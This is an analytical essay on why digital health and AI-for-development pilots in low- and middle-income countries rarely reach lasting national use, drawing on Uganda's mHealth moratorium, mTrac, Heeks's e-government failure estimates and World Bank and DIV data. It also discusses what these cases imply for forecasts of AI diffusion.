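# Why AI-for-development pilots rarely scale, and what that implies for forecasts of AI diffusion

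## What are pilots, scale-up and diffusion, and how are they connected?

Many digital services in poorer countries begin as pilots. A pilot is a time-limited trial of a service in a few places, usually with outside money and staff. For example, an aid agency might pay for training in two districts, where health workers then report malaria cases by text message for a year. Scale-up is the move from a pilot to routine use across a country or a whole service, with a lasting institution, usually a ministry, funding and running it. Many pilots never make that move, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) pilots will make it matters for forecasts of how fast AI will spread. The best-known case of pilots failing to scale comes from Uganda, where the Ministry of Health ordered a halt to new digital health projects in January 2012.

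### Uganda's moratorium

By then Uganda had many trials in mobile health (mHealth), meaning health care supported by phones and other portable devices. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, mapped the projects of 2010, and the map became notorious in the field. *ICTs to transform health in Africa*, a World Bank blog post illustrated with such a map, put the number of pilots at more than 50 and predicted that most would never get past the pilot stage. Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, wrote that the map showed potentially redundant investments, made when projects had little planning and few ways of sharing information.

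A map of projects can't show whether neighbouring ones did the same job. *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (McCann, 2012), written while David McCann worked as a technologist for UNICEF in Uganda, gives an example of such overlap. One project tracked medicine shortages in Moroto with 50 Samsung devices and solar chargers, and a similar one in Gulu used BlackBerries. The two probably could not share data. When the ministry met large aid organisations to ask whether their systems could be connected, one replied that its software ran on a relational database, "so in theory, yes". A great deal of software runs on relational databases, so the reply did not settle whether the systems could be connected in practice. Meanwhile, a technician at the ministry was moving dozens of old databases into DHIS2, the open-source software that Uganda had chosen for its national health statistics.

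James Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, says the order (ADM 45/273/01) barred new digital health projects, subject to certain approval procedures, until the ministry had written comprehensive guidelines. Other accounts describe a broader order. Barteit, Jahn and colleagues (2019), in *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, write that Uganda halted all national mHealth initiatives and stopped the pilots. The narrower version is probably right, because Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), two of whom worked at the ministry, also describe a moratorium on new activities in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*.

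The ministry first wanted rules and the authority to make projects follow them. According to *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017), future projects had to be sustainable, comply with the ministry's existing laws and data requirements, and be interoperable (able to exchange data with other systems). McCann explained in a comment under the post that the government wanted to maintain one database, and donors' projects had to be able to supply data to it.

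The ministry was still working on the rules in January 2015, when it gathered 163 people in Kampala to discuss a draft framework and asked each to write a top priority on a card. Of the 132 answers that Mukooyo and colleagues sorted, 36 concerned information services and applications, 31 concerned technical standards, and only two fell under financial management. Uganda launched its national policy and strategy in May 2018, according to MEASURE Evaluation's *Building a Strong and Interoperable Digital Health Information System for Uganda*, more than six years after the halt. The problem persisted. ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda’s New Digital Health Strategy* (2023), a guest post by Clare Ashaba, again put the number of innovations piloted over the past decade at more than 50, many of them by then redundant, and noted that the government had announced a moratorium on pilots before.

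People in the field call this pilotitis, which Perrin Franck, Babington-Ashaye and colleagues (2023) define in *iCHECK-DH* as a tendency to concentrate on small, short-term pilots instead of putting health technologies to use at scale. The term describes a pattern of organisations starting many pilots and scaling up few, so it is little help in judging any one project. A pilot that shows a tool is useless and then stops has served its purpose. Barteit and colleagues defend pilots on these grounds, as an inexpensive test before a large investment, provided they have clear objectives and their results are measured.

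### Three meanings of "scale"

People say a service has scaled when it has many users, when the government owns it, or when its use has lasted. These can happen years apart. A useful case is mTrac, one of the few projects the ministry approved for expansion during the moratorium. Health workers use their own phones to text weekly counts of notifiable diseases and malaria medicines to a central database. District staff check the figures, which then go into DHIS2.

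A non-profit, the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics, first tried mTrac in two districts in 2009 and 2010. By March 2013 it covered government health facilities in all 112 districts, and by June 2015 it covered about 4,400 facilities, including private ones. If scale means users, mTrac scaled quickly, but the ministry was slower to take ownership. Huang and colleagues report that the start-up cost about US$4.5 million, mainly from international donors. The ministry then took over some of the recurrent costs (the yearly costs of running a service after launch), chiefly internet connections and software maintenance, but not the cost of the text messages. Since the service consists of text messages, the ministry only partly owned it. mTrac was still in use in 2018, when the national database was receiving 10,000 to 16,000 messages a week, according to SDSN TReNDS's *Data Sharing via SMS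 Strengthens Uganda’s Health System* (2018), a case study from a research network on development data.

Ownership can lag much further behind use. On 31 March 2026, Makerere University's School of Public Health handed 16 digital systems to the ministry, after 15 years of work and US$103.8 million in US government grants. The systems were in wide use well before the handover. Makerere University's *Mak Transitions $100 Million Digital Health Systems Assets to Health Ministry* (2026), a celebratory account of the university's own programme, puts electronic medical record coverage at 86% in 2024, up from 50% in 2020, and reporting through DHIS2 at 98% in 2025, up from 58% in 2020.

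Nobody can know yet whether this use will outlast American funding. At the ceremony Diana Atwine, the ministry's top civil servant, said that ownership would require maintenance and continued investment in people, and asked that the country not lose the technical staff who had built the systems. Four months earlier CQUIN (2025), a network of HIV programmes, had heard at its annual meeting that donors were cutting their support for UgandaEMR, the country's electronic record system, leaving a gap for the government to fill. Use can also decline while a system stays switched on. An evaluation that Huang and colleagues cite found 85% of monthly outpatient reports complete by 2012/13, soon after DHIS2 arrived in every district. Makerere University's series starts at 58% in 2020. The two figures may well count different forms, in which case there was no decline, but counting connected districts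 would not show a decline even if there had been one.

Counts of "scaled" tools therefore need careful interpretation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the digital-health initiative Digital Square identified 91 digital tools in Uganda and classed 42 of them as scaled nationally. How strongly this counts against pilotitis depends on whether all 42 had a place in the government's budget or were merely available everywhere, because scale-up in the strict sense requires wide use, ownership and permanence.

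Scaling up does not guarantee benefit. In Rwanda, a text-message reporting system for community health workers reached national scale, but mothers and children made more use of health services only where the district got more staff, equipment, training and supervision as well (Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*).

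### AI for development

AI for development means the use of AI to improve services or living standards in low- and middle-income countries, whether a ministry, a charity or a company runs it. The World Bank sorts economies by national income per person into four groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. "Low- and middle-income" covers the first three, a range so wide that advice drawn from one country may be useless in another. Huang and colleagues compared Uganda, then a low-income country, with China, then an upper-middle-income one. China had invested about US$100 million in its disease-reporting system, more than twenty times the start-up cost of Uganda's mTrac, and 68,000 facilities were using the Chinese system by the end of 2010.

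Some of this AI is predictive, meaning it estimates or classifies something specific. Abdi and colleagues consider software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis the example closest to routine use in Africa. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends using it in place of human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. Across five African studies, all at high risk of bias, such software flagged about 87% of people with the disease and correctly cleared about 74% of those without it.

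Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has been used at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians there worked with a decision-support tool built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Independent physicians rated the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The study was not randomised and did not report whether patients fared better.

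The Nairobi tool is also an example of front-end use, in which citizens or frontline staff such as nurses and teachers use the AI themselves. In back-office use, the users are small specialist teams inside government, such as epidemiologists forecasting an outbreak. Researchers built many machine-learning models to forecast COVID-19 cases, but Abdi and colleagues found no African evaluation showing that such forecasts had changed decisions or outcomes. The distinction affects what counts as scale, because a forecasting model may need only a dozen users to serve a whole country, while a tool for nurses with that many users is still a pilot.

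### What a diffusion forecast predicts

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people or organisations. Much of the early theory came from marketing and economics, as Huang and colleagues note, so it described products spreading from the first buyers to everyone else through competition and millions of separate decisions. Public services seldom work like that. Clinics adopt a system because a ministry instructs them to and they can hardly refuse. Their staff may or may not later come to treat it as a normal part of the job, a stage Huang and colleagues call acceptance.

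Forecasters of diffusion should therefore specify which of several quantities they are predicting. Adoption lag is how long a technology takes to arrive in a given country or agency after it first becomes available. Reach is the share of people or agencies that use it at all, and forecasters often draw its growth as an S-shaped curve. Depth is how much of users' work depends on the technology.

Uganda's adoption of the DHIS reporting software came after a long lag, but its reach then grew quickly. Developers in South Africa produced the first version in 1996, and Uganda's ministry made a later version, DHIS2, its only approved national system in January 2011. That is a lag of about 15 years if the two versions count as a single technology. DHIS2 then took 18 months to reach all 112 districts.

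mTrac's weak point was depth of use. Reporting rates are a rough gauge of depth, since a clinic that skips every other week does not depend on the system. In the first week of 2015, nearly two years after mTrac had reached every district, the reporting rate for its weekly form was around 50%. It rose to 68% by that December, and UNICEF Uganda's *mTrac* puts the rate of complete, on-time reports at nearly 80% in the second quarter of 2016. The rate was also fragile. When the ministry introduced changes to the system in the first quarter of the 2015/16 financial year, 39 of the 112 districts had reporting rates below half; two quarters later only three did. Sending a report is also a fairly shallow use of the system. Huang and colleagues found that districts with reporting rates above 90% were acting on the data, but that in many of the others drug shortages were common even though the information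 needed to prevent them was available.

Progress on one of these measures doesn't guarantee progress on the others, because different obstacles hold them back. A single donor can end a country's adoption lag by bringing in a crate of phones. Reach depends on what people already own and can afford, and often on an official order. In a survey of 34 African countries in 2019–2021 that Abdi and colleagues cite, 84% of adults owned a mobile phone but only 45% could use the internet on one, so a text-message service could reach many more adults than an online chatbot. Depth requires the work around the technology to change as well. Village health volunteers in Uganda once used mTrac to report their stocks of medicines. The national supply chain could not respond to the growing number of shortages they reported, and that part of mTrac went on hold.

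### Failed projects and slow technologies

A pilot is a single project, while a diffusion forecast is about a technology, which can spread even when most of its pilots fail. *Scaling Up mHealth* reports that of 36 Ugandan mHealth initiatives in 2008 and 2009, about 23 never got past the pilot phase. Yet by March 2013, government health facilities in every district had a system for reporting by text message. If 50 projects compete to do a job that needs only one system, 49 can fail and the technology can still reach every clinic.

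A technology can also spread without a public programme if private firms copy what works. *Strengthening scaling up through learning from implementation* calls this "spontaneous scaling up" and describes an attempt to rely on it in Bangladesh, with a service that connected informal village doctors to a call centre. Too few clients used the service to make the call centre's share of the income worthwhile, and it failed as originally designed. In a local survey, only half of mobile phone owners knew how to send a text.

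There is also a decent case for the more pessimistic reading, that the failure of most pilots means the technology will spread slowly. mTrac spread because donors paid for it and the ministry allowed it. If most pilots fail because they lack things their rivals also lack, such as a budget after the grant ends or a connection to national data, then each failure is evidence about the next project, and the technology as a whole will probably be slow to spread. Joseph (2026) takes roughly this view of AI in health care in *From pilot to policy*, arguing that very few AI pilots in developing countries reach nationwide deployment, though this is an opinion article and gives no count. If the failed pilots were mostly duplicates that lost to a better-connected competitor, their failure would be much weaker evidence about how fast the technology will spread. The fate of past pilots is some of the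 best evidence available on how AI might spread through public services in these countries, but it is unclear whether the failure of most pilots shows that a technology will spread slowly or only that most individual projects fail.

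## How many pilots reach lasting national use?

Nobody knows what share of digital pilots in poorer countries turn into lasting national services. To find out, researchers would have to list every pilot that began in a country in a given year, then check on each one several years after the outside money ended. No large study appears to have done this. The success rates that people cite measure other things, such as whether a computer system met its goals, whether evaluators graded a loan as satisfactory, or whether an invention reached a million people. These rates range from zero to about 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted and how they defined success.

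### Heeks's e-government estimates

The most familiar figures come from Richard Heeks, who studies information systems in developing countries at the University of Manchester. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reports his 2003 estimate that 35% of e-government projects in these countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. E-government means any use of information technology by public bodies, such as payroll software or websites for paying tax.

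A project counts as a success only if most of the groups involved attain their major goals without significant undesirable results. A total failure is a system that nobody ever put into use, or that its owners abandoned immediately. Partial failure covers everything in between. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, puts two very different cases in this category. In South Africa's North-West Province, rural communities at first liked a set of touch-screen information kiosks, but the content was neither local nor up to date, and the kiosks were gone within a year. At Ghana's Volta River Authority, a new accounts and personnel system pleased most finance managers, while some junior staff resented it and would not use it. The claim that 85% of projects fail adds the 35% that are total failures to the 50% that are partial failures, so it counts the Ghanaian system as a failure along with the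 kiosks.

These definitions also fit pilots badly, because a trial in two districts could meet all its goals, end on schedule and count as a success without spreading. An earlier workshop report, *Information Technology, Government and Development* (Heeks 1998), lists "replication failures", meaning successful pilots that nobody can reproduce on a larger scale. The three-way classification of 2003 has no separate category for them.

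Heeks had little evidence to work with. Writers usually cite the working paper *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (Heeks, 2003) for the percentages, but in its abstract Heeks claims only that a majority of projects fail totally or partially. In the African article, Heeks calls the evidence base "not strong" and says that even aid donors rarely seem to produce evaluation reports. The firmest count there comes from a survey of 11 African e-government projects, of which two failed totally, nine failed partially and none succeeded. Heeks also cites a 1992 review of World Bank computer projects in African governments, almost all of which partially failed, and a study of personnel systems in three governments, all of which missed their stated objectives.

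Eleven projects are too few to establish a success rate. If the true rate were 15%, a random sample of 11 would contain no successes about one time in six (0.85^11 ≈ 0.17), and a true rate of 5% or 10% would produce that result more often. The survey is decent evidence that success was uncommon, but almost no evidence that the rate was 15% in particular.

The older estimate was even less precise, with 80% given as both a maximum and a minimum. In the 1998 workshop report, Heeks offers a "guesstimate" that up to 80% of public-sector computer applications fail, but the abstract of Heeks's talk in the same document gives the failure rate as quite possibly at least 80%. Both figures cover government computing in general, including in rich countries.

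Estimates like these gain authority as people repeat them. An article in The Conversation gives 30% total failures, 50–60% partial failures and fewer than 20% successes, and applies them to digital government worldwide. It attributes the partial failures to budget overruns and missed deadlines, which is a different test from Heeks's. Córdova and Peixoto's *Digital government in developing countries* credits the figure of "fewer than 20 percent" to the World Bank's 2016 report on digital technology. That report's chapter on public services cites Heeks's 2003 work, so the Bank's figure may well be Heeks's estimate. Other writers have attributed the 85% to the World Bank. A reader who sees the number in three places may think three groups have measured it, when all three may be repeating one estimate that wasn't based on measurement.

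Later research hasn't supplied a better rate. Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, reviewed 64 studies and extracted 18 causes of failure and 181 root causes. They found the studies mostly by searching for phrases such as "e-government project failure" and "barriers of e-government systems", so their review is useful for learning about causes but can't be used to estimate how common failure is. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (2025), citing a 2023 work by Smith and Lie, repeats the general view that development projects using information and communication technology (ICT) fail more often than they succeed and that this has changed little over time.

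One of the Tanzanian cases that Nyansiro and colleagues describe also shows how much the date of the count matters. The government launched Mwananchi, a web portal for citizens, in 2009 and revamped it in 2014, but later abandoned it. An evaluator who visited in 2010 or 2014 could reasonably have recorded it as a live national system.

### The World Bank's ratings

The World Bank has a far larger sample, and its results look much better. According to *Has e-government improved governance?*, a blog post by the Bank's governance specialist Zahid Hasnain, almost a third of roughly 530 e-government projects that the Bank had funded over 20 years were unsatisfactory, which was worse than its typical project. Just over two-thirds were still in the satisfactory range, more than four times Heeks's 15%.

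The most likely explanation is that the Bank's test is easier to pass. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* used outcome scores on a six-point scale from the Bank's internal evaluation unit. Evaluators score a project against its own objectives around the time it closes. A project that met its goal of installing tax software in every district office can earn a good score even if half the offices stop using the software three years later. Most of these projects were also loans to governments, which had agreed to the work and would have to repay the money. A charity's trial in two districts starts with much less official backing, so the Bank's success rate is probably too high for pilots, even ignoring whether the systems lasted.

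Another evaluation shows how far the rate varies with the type of project. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group's *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011) examined the Bank's ICT work from 2003 to 2010:

- Of the lending operations to reform telecommunications rules and markets, 60% achieved their objectives.
- Three-quarters of the telecommunications investments by the International Finance Corporation, the part of the Bank that invests in private companies, achieved theirs.
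- Of the projects to bring phone and internet access to poor or underserved people, only 30% did.

The evaluators called the Bank's record on ICT applications, the category closest to digital public services, "modest". About 1,300 projects, 74% of those the Bank approved in the period, had an ICT component.

Later writing sometimes applied the 30% figure too broadly. The headline of Vota's *A Great Success* (2011) presented it as a 70% failure rate for projects to increase internet access, which was roughly fair, and Vota meant it as praise for the Bank's candour. But a later post that linked to the article described a 70% failure rate in a study of the Bank's "ICT4D projects", a label that covers practically any use of ICT for development. Vota also described 60% as the success rate for the Bank's whole ICT strategy, when the evaluators had given that figure for regulatory reform. A post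 on the World Bank's Development Impact blog was sceptical of the whole evaluation, because records were patchy and it revealed little about impact.

Most of the access projects failed, but the technology they promoted spread anyway. Many of the projects were slow to start, and private mobile networks reached customers first. By 2010 developing countries had 3.9 billion mobile subscriptions, or 68 for every 100 people. A forecaster who inferred from the projects' 70% failure rate that phones would spread slowly would have been badly wrong. But private companies were competing to sell phones. Software for reporting malaria cases has one likely buyer, the health ministry, so if a public project fails, there may be no one else to spread the software.

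### An innovation fund's portfolio

The closest thing to a success rate for small trials comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund started in 2010 by USAID, the US aid agency that closed in 2025. DIV paid for pilots, tests and expansions of new ideas. Duflo and Kremer (2023) report that nine of the 41 innovations it funded in its first two years, or 22%, reached more than a million people. With only 41 cases, the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37%.

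For ordinary pilots, 22% is probably optimistic, because DIV chose carefully. USAID (2022) counted 252 awards from 11,762 applications, or about one in 47. If the early applicants faced similar odds, only about one application in 200 led to something that reached a million people, so measuring success per application instead of per award lowers the rate by a factor of about 50. Most of those applicants never received DIV's money, so it would be wrong to call them failed pilots.

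Reaching a million people is also a different goal from lasting national use. A million users would be nearly everyone in Eswatini but a small minority in Uganda, which has well over 40 million people. An innovation can also reach a million people without a government owning it or paying for it. Sasha Gallant of DIV told Devex that a good number of the fund's innovations had reached millions of people, but mostly by routes outside USAID. DIV's portfolio also isn't limited to technology. One of its best-known grantees, the Indian charity Pratham, had developed a way of teaching children according to what they already know, and outside funders put up US$25 million to expand the method to 12 African countries. Results from such a mixed portfolio may not carry over to digital services.

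The number of users is a poor measure of a service's effect on government. U-Report, a text-message service in Uganda that polls citizens on public issues and passes the answers to members of parliament, had close to 300,000 registered users when the World Bank reviewed it for its 2016 report. Nearly half had some university education, and a quarter were government employees. The Bank's team found no noticeable government action as a result. Across the 17 digital schemes for citizens' complaints and opinions in the review, including U-Report, government response was high in three, medium in three and low in 11. Maji Matone in Tanzania attracted far less use. Its organisers expected 3,000 text messages in the first six months and received 53 before they gave up on the mobile platform. The team picked cases that had attracted media and donor attention and had some data on use, so even this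 low tally leaves out schemes too obscure to have been recorded.

DIV's results also suggest that a fund can do well even when most of its projects fall short of wide use. Duflo and Kremer write that most innovations have modest effects or do not work out, as in venture capital, and that a few large successes account for most of the benefits. Nine of DIV's 41 innovations reached a million people, and economists could put a dollar value on five of those. By 2019 the five had produced US$281 million in social benefits, 17 times what the fund had spent, which implies spending of about US$16.5 million. Kremer helped to found DIV, and Gallant co-authored the analysis behind the 17-fold return, so this is an inside view. But even if the true return was a third as large, the benefits were still more than five times the spending.

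In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas found that, among the portfolio's awards from 2010 to 2014, innovations were more likely to reach a million people if they used existing distribution networks, cost little per person and built on rigorous evaluations. The 22% is therefore an average over projects with quite different prospects, and a forecaster who knows a project's unit cost and distribution plan should be able to estimate its chances more accurately than by using the average.

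### Do nine in ten digital health pilots fail?

This version of pilotitis appears in presentations and company blogs. KMS Technology, a software firm, opens an interview with the consultant Julien Willard by stating that "a staggering nine out of ten digital health pilots fail to scale". The firm doesn't say who counted the pilots, where the pilots ran or how long anyone followed them. Willard's remarks concern large companies that run pilots for show, with no budget to continue them. Much of the discussion is about the pharmaceutical business, so the interview would be a poor basis for a claim about clinics in Malawi even if the number had a source.

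Academic writers tend to make vaguer, safer claims. Ebenso, Namisango and colleagues (2025), in *The scale-up and sustainability of digital health interventions*, write that reports from low- and middle-income countries tend to cover pilots of 12 to 24 months and that most pilots are "seldom brought to scale". They are introducing a collection of eight papers and don't count how many pilots scaled. No study of a defined group of pilots appears to support the "nine in ten" figure, so it is best treated as a saying until someone produces one.

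The Ugandan count from 2008 and 2009 is more useful because it includes the total number of initiatives. Of the 36, 23 had stalled, a failure rate of 64%, well below 90%. But the other 13 did not necessarily become national services, and a stricter test could raise the failure rate to 90% or more. Digital Square's pandemic-era list of Ugandan tools gives a much more favorable picture, but it overstates survival because a list of existing tools leaves out most of those already abandoned.

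Surveys of governments have a related weakness. *mHealth* (2011) reports the World Health Organization's 2009 survey, in which 83% of the 112 responding countries had at least one mobile health service. Apart from well-established types such as call centres and emergency lines, about two-thirds of the programmes were pilots or informal. Only 12% of the countries had evaluated any of their programmes.

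The two-thirds figure is the share of programmes that were pilots at the time of the survey, not the share of pilots that failed. Suppose a country starts ten one-year pilots every year, and two of each ten become services that last a decade. In the first year, every programme is a pilot. Eventually, ten pilots run alongside 20 lasting services, so pilots make up only a third of the total, even though 80% of them still fail. Mobile health was young in 2009, so pilots would have dominated any survey that year, however many of them later became lasting services.

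### Rich governments and firms

Large projects also fail in rich countries. The British government's National Programme for IT had a budget of £12.4 billion and was meant to give the National Health Service shared electronic records. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* calls it "quite possibly the world's largest e-government failure", but classes it as a partial failure because some of it worked. The briefing adds that such labels change, and that people might judge the programme a success five or ten years later.

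The best-known research on typical projects is Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), which compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 IT projects, most of them in American public agencies. The average overrun was a tolerable 27%, but that figure combines many unremarkable projects with a few ruinous ones. One project in six ran over its budget by 200% on average, and over its schedule by almost 70%. Poorer countries have ruinous projects too. Nyansiro and colleagues cite a revenue system in the South African municipality of eThekwini, begun in 2003 and finished in 2016, with an overrun of 666%. This single case shows that overruns in South Africa can be as bad, though not that they are generally worse.

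Some rich-country figures look worse than Heeks's. The Standish Group, an American research firm, put the success rate of US federal IT projects with labour costs of at least US$10 million at 6.4% for 2003 to 2012, less than half of Heeks's rate for developing countries. The gap probably reflects Standish's criteria rather than worse management of IT in the US. Standish looked only at large projects and required them to be on time, on budget and satisfactory to their users, a standard that few large projects in any country would meet.

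AI in the British government has followed a pattern similar to Uganda's. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37% had put AI to use, usually in only one or two ways, while 70% were piloting or planning it. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported few examples of successful adoption at scale and no systematic way of gathering lessons from pilots. AI has improved greatly since the survey, so the 37% figure is surely out of date, but better models do not by themselves help departments learn from one another.

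Most rich governments couldn't calculate a success rate. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, which covers 36 mostly rich member countries and eight candidates, finds that most members monitor their digital investments but only half actively evaluate the results. It also finds that few measure the impact of AI in government. Heeks's 2003 complaint that aid donors' evaluations were missing would apply fairly well to the OECD's members today.

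Private firms also struggle to turn AI pilots into lasting use, but the best-known figure about them is misleading. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News outlets turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail". The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects, and it relied heavily on what managers said about their own results. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached successful use. By these figures, 75% of the organisations that ran a pilot failed to reach successful use. General-purpose chatbots were more widely adopted, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting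 that they had deployed them.

### Is the problem peculiar to poorer countries?

The main counts look like this side by side:

| Who counted | What they counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance*, quoting Heeks | E-government in developing countries (an estimate, 2003) | Most groups met their major goals, no significant undesirable results | 15% |
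| Heeks | 11 African e-government projects | The same | 0 of 11 |
| World Bank | About 530 e-government projects with Bank funding | Satisfactory rating | Just over two-thirds |
| World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group | Bank projects to widen phone and internet access, 2003–10 | Met objectives | 30% |
| Duflo and Kremer | 41 innovations with DIV funding | Reached over a million people | 9 of 41 (22%) |
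| *Scaling Up mHealth* | 36 Ugandan mobile health initiatives, 2008–09 | Got past the pilot phase | About 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 IT projects, mostly American | Avoided an extreme cost overrun | About five in six |
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations that piloted task-specific AI tools | Successful use after the pilot | About a quarter |

No two rows from different researchers use the same test, so subtracting a poor-country rate from a rich-country one is meaningless. DIV's 22% concerns inventions that reached a million people and the MIT report's 25% concerns office software, so their closeness is a coincidence.

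Heeks's estimates come nearest to a like-for-like comparison, since one person made them with similar categories in mind. In 1998 Heeks guessed that around 80% of government computer systems fail in some way, and in 2003 that 85% do in developing countries. Both guesses are too rough to show a real difference. The gap is larger for total failures. The Communication Initiative, summarising a 2002 article by Heeks, gives a fifth to a quarter for rich countries, compared with the 35% for developing ones. If the estimates are anywhere near right, disappointing results are normal everywhere, and a larger share of systems in poorer countries never run. Heeks warned in the same article that there was little hard evidence from poorer countries, so even this modest gap is uncertain.

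Comparisons among poorer countries, where a single funder rated every project on the same scale, give better evidence that local conditions matter. The World Bank found that its 530 projects scored higher in countries with stronger government institutions, after allowing for economic growth and for each project's length and size. World Bank staff reported that the pattern also held after controlling for income. This suggests that the quality of a country's institutions matters apart from its income, and that a project may be more likely to succeed in a poor country with a capable civil service than in a richer country without one. However, this is a correlation, and project scores varied considerably within countries, so knowing the country still leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a project will succeed.

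These numbers are good evidence that digital projects in poorer countries usually disappoint, but not that they do so far more often than projects elsewhere. The bigger difference may be in who pays for the pilots. A British department normally pilots a tool with its own budget and staff, and the department still exists when the pilot ends. Many pilots in Uganda or Malawi belong to a donor's project with a closing date. None of the rates isolates the effect of that arrangement, because the World Bank scores projects at about the time their funding ends and DIV's count doesn't separate results by who was paying.

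## Why do pilots stop when the outside project ends?

Pilots usually stop when the outside money ends because nobody in the government has the budget, the authority or a strong enough reason to continue them. This can happen even after an encouraging trial. The New Zealand government paid for TXTTaofitapaa, a text-message programme to help smokers in Samoa quit. *Factors influencing the sustainability of digital health interventions in low-resource settings* (McCool, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) reports that quit rates rose in a small, non-randomised trial. Two years later the programme was still "on the shelf". Nobody had secured it a place in the tobacco-control budget, a major restructuring had begun just as it was due to start, and there was too little local money to cover its hidden costs.

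### From the grant to the ministry

Pilots often stop partly because donors prefer funding new tools to maintaining old ones. A donor can announce a new tool and a researcher can publish a trial of it, but few people are promoted for keeping a five-year-old text-message service running. There is little direct evidence about these motives, and donors may not be unusual in preferring new projects. *Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021) found that government telecentres (public rooms with computers and internet access) in northern Ghana kept failing while the people responsible continued to plan new ones.

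The non-profit running a pilot often hires its own staff to train nurses, fix phones and chase missing reports. This improves the pilot but hides how much work the service needs. McCool and colleagues admit that their evaluation in Samoa did not fully capture the work of people outside the project's budget. In the Cook Islands, health ministry staff periodically left their usual roles to support a similar programme. When a project team leaves, the ministry may never have seen a realistic estimate of the work it is taking on.

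When the outside project ends, the service needs a responsible official and a line in the annual budget. Joanne Peter writes in *From Pilot to Public Scale* that few health budgets have a line for digital tools, so a ministry can approve a tool and still have no regular way to pay for it. Peter advises HealthTech Hub Africa, a programme for health start-ups run by the non-profit Jhpiego, and draws on its founders' experience rather than a count of cases.

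Formal ownership is not enough either. Ghana's telecentres belonged to the district assemblies, which are local governments, but one official told Ayoung and Abbott that the assembly understood this only after the centres had opened. The assemblies received money from central government irregularly and treated the centres as peripheral. Managers waited weeks for stationery or repairs and had to pay their takings into the assembly's main account. Five of the eight centres in the study had closed.

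Even a ministry with money may be unable to spend it on the tool. According to Peter, governments designed their procurement systems for tangible goods such as drugs, hospital beds and vehicles, and a service contract for a cloud-based chatbot doesn't fit the templates. A pilot can avoid this problem because the donor does the buying. When the pilot ends, the ministry must write an unfamiliar contract, and if its rules require open bidding, the firm that ran the pilot may lose. A public body can also buy a flawed system. Nyansiro and colleagues report that Tanzania's national health insurer accepted an electronic claims system with critical features missing, and another project had to fix it.

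Solving these problems takes time, and the official who wanted the pilot may leave before they are solved. The University of Manchester workshop report of 1998 lists systems that worked only briefly, until the donor, the champion or the consultants moved on. Heeks considered leadership probably the most critical requirement for e-government in Africa, and thought that few senior officials felt willing or able to provide it. If so, a champion who leaves will be hard to replace.

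It is hard to say which of these obstacles matters most. McCool and colleagues compare the Samoan service with four others they had worked on. India's quit-smoking messages had two ministries' support and were still running, although recruiting by phone had signed up people who had never smoked. A New Zealand service for pregnant women was also running, in two health districts. An app for family-planning workers had stopped in mainland Tanzania, but a revised version had reached scale in Zanzibar. A Kenyan app for training health workers was available in app stores. The team concludes that the people who will run a service after the pilot should help plan it from the start. That is sensible, but Samoa's health ministry was involved early and the service still stalled.

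The larger synthesis by Nyansiro and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because the order of its factors depends on what is counted. They rank poor specification of what a system must do as the most prevalent factor, with 22 root causes, followed by project management with 19 and missing features with 16. These numbers count distinct root causes, not failed projects. By the number of works they cite for each factor, project management comes first with 12, while poor specification has eight, weak support from top managers six and procurement only three. Procurement may look minor because studies of government systems tend to begin after the government has bought one.

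### The design–reality gap

Heeks's model combines most of these obstacles in a single score. A design–reality gap is the distance between what a system's design assumes and the conditions where people use it. Heeks argued in 2003 that oversized gaps are the underlying cause of e-government failure in developing countries. The model has seven dimensions:

- **Information:** the data that the system needs and that people really use.
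- **Technology:** equipment, software, power and connections.
- **Processes:** the steps by which people do the work.
- **Objectives and values:** what the people involved want, including their politics and culture.
- **Staffing and skills:** how many staff there are and what they can do.
- **Management systems and structures:** who owns the system and who reports to whom.
- **Other resources:** time and money.

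An assessor scores each dimension from 0, meaning no gap, to 10, meaning a gap very likely to cause failure, and adds the seven scores. In the original method, researchers choose the scores from their own findings, sometimes in a workshop with the people involved. Ayoung and Abbott give five bands for the total, adapted from Heeks's 2003 paper:

- 0–14: the project may well succeed.
- 15–28: it might be a partial failure.
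- 29–42: it might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure.
- 43–56: it may well fail.
- 57–70: it will almost certainly fail.

Every band except the lowest adds "unless action is taken to close design-reality gaps".

In this invented example, a donor pays for a one-year pilot of an AI triage tool in six rural clinics. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms on a tablet, and the tool suggests whether to treat the patient there or refer them to hospital. The scores are illustrative.

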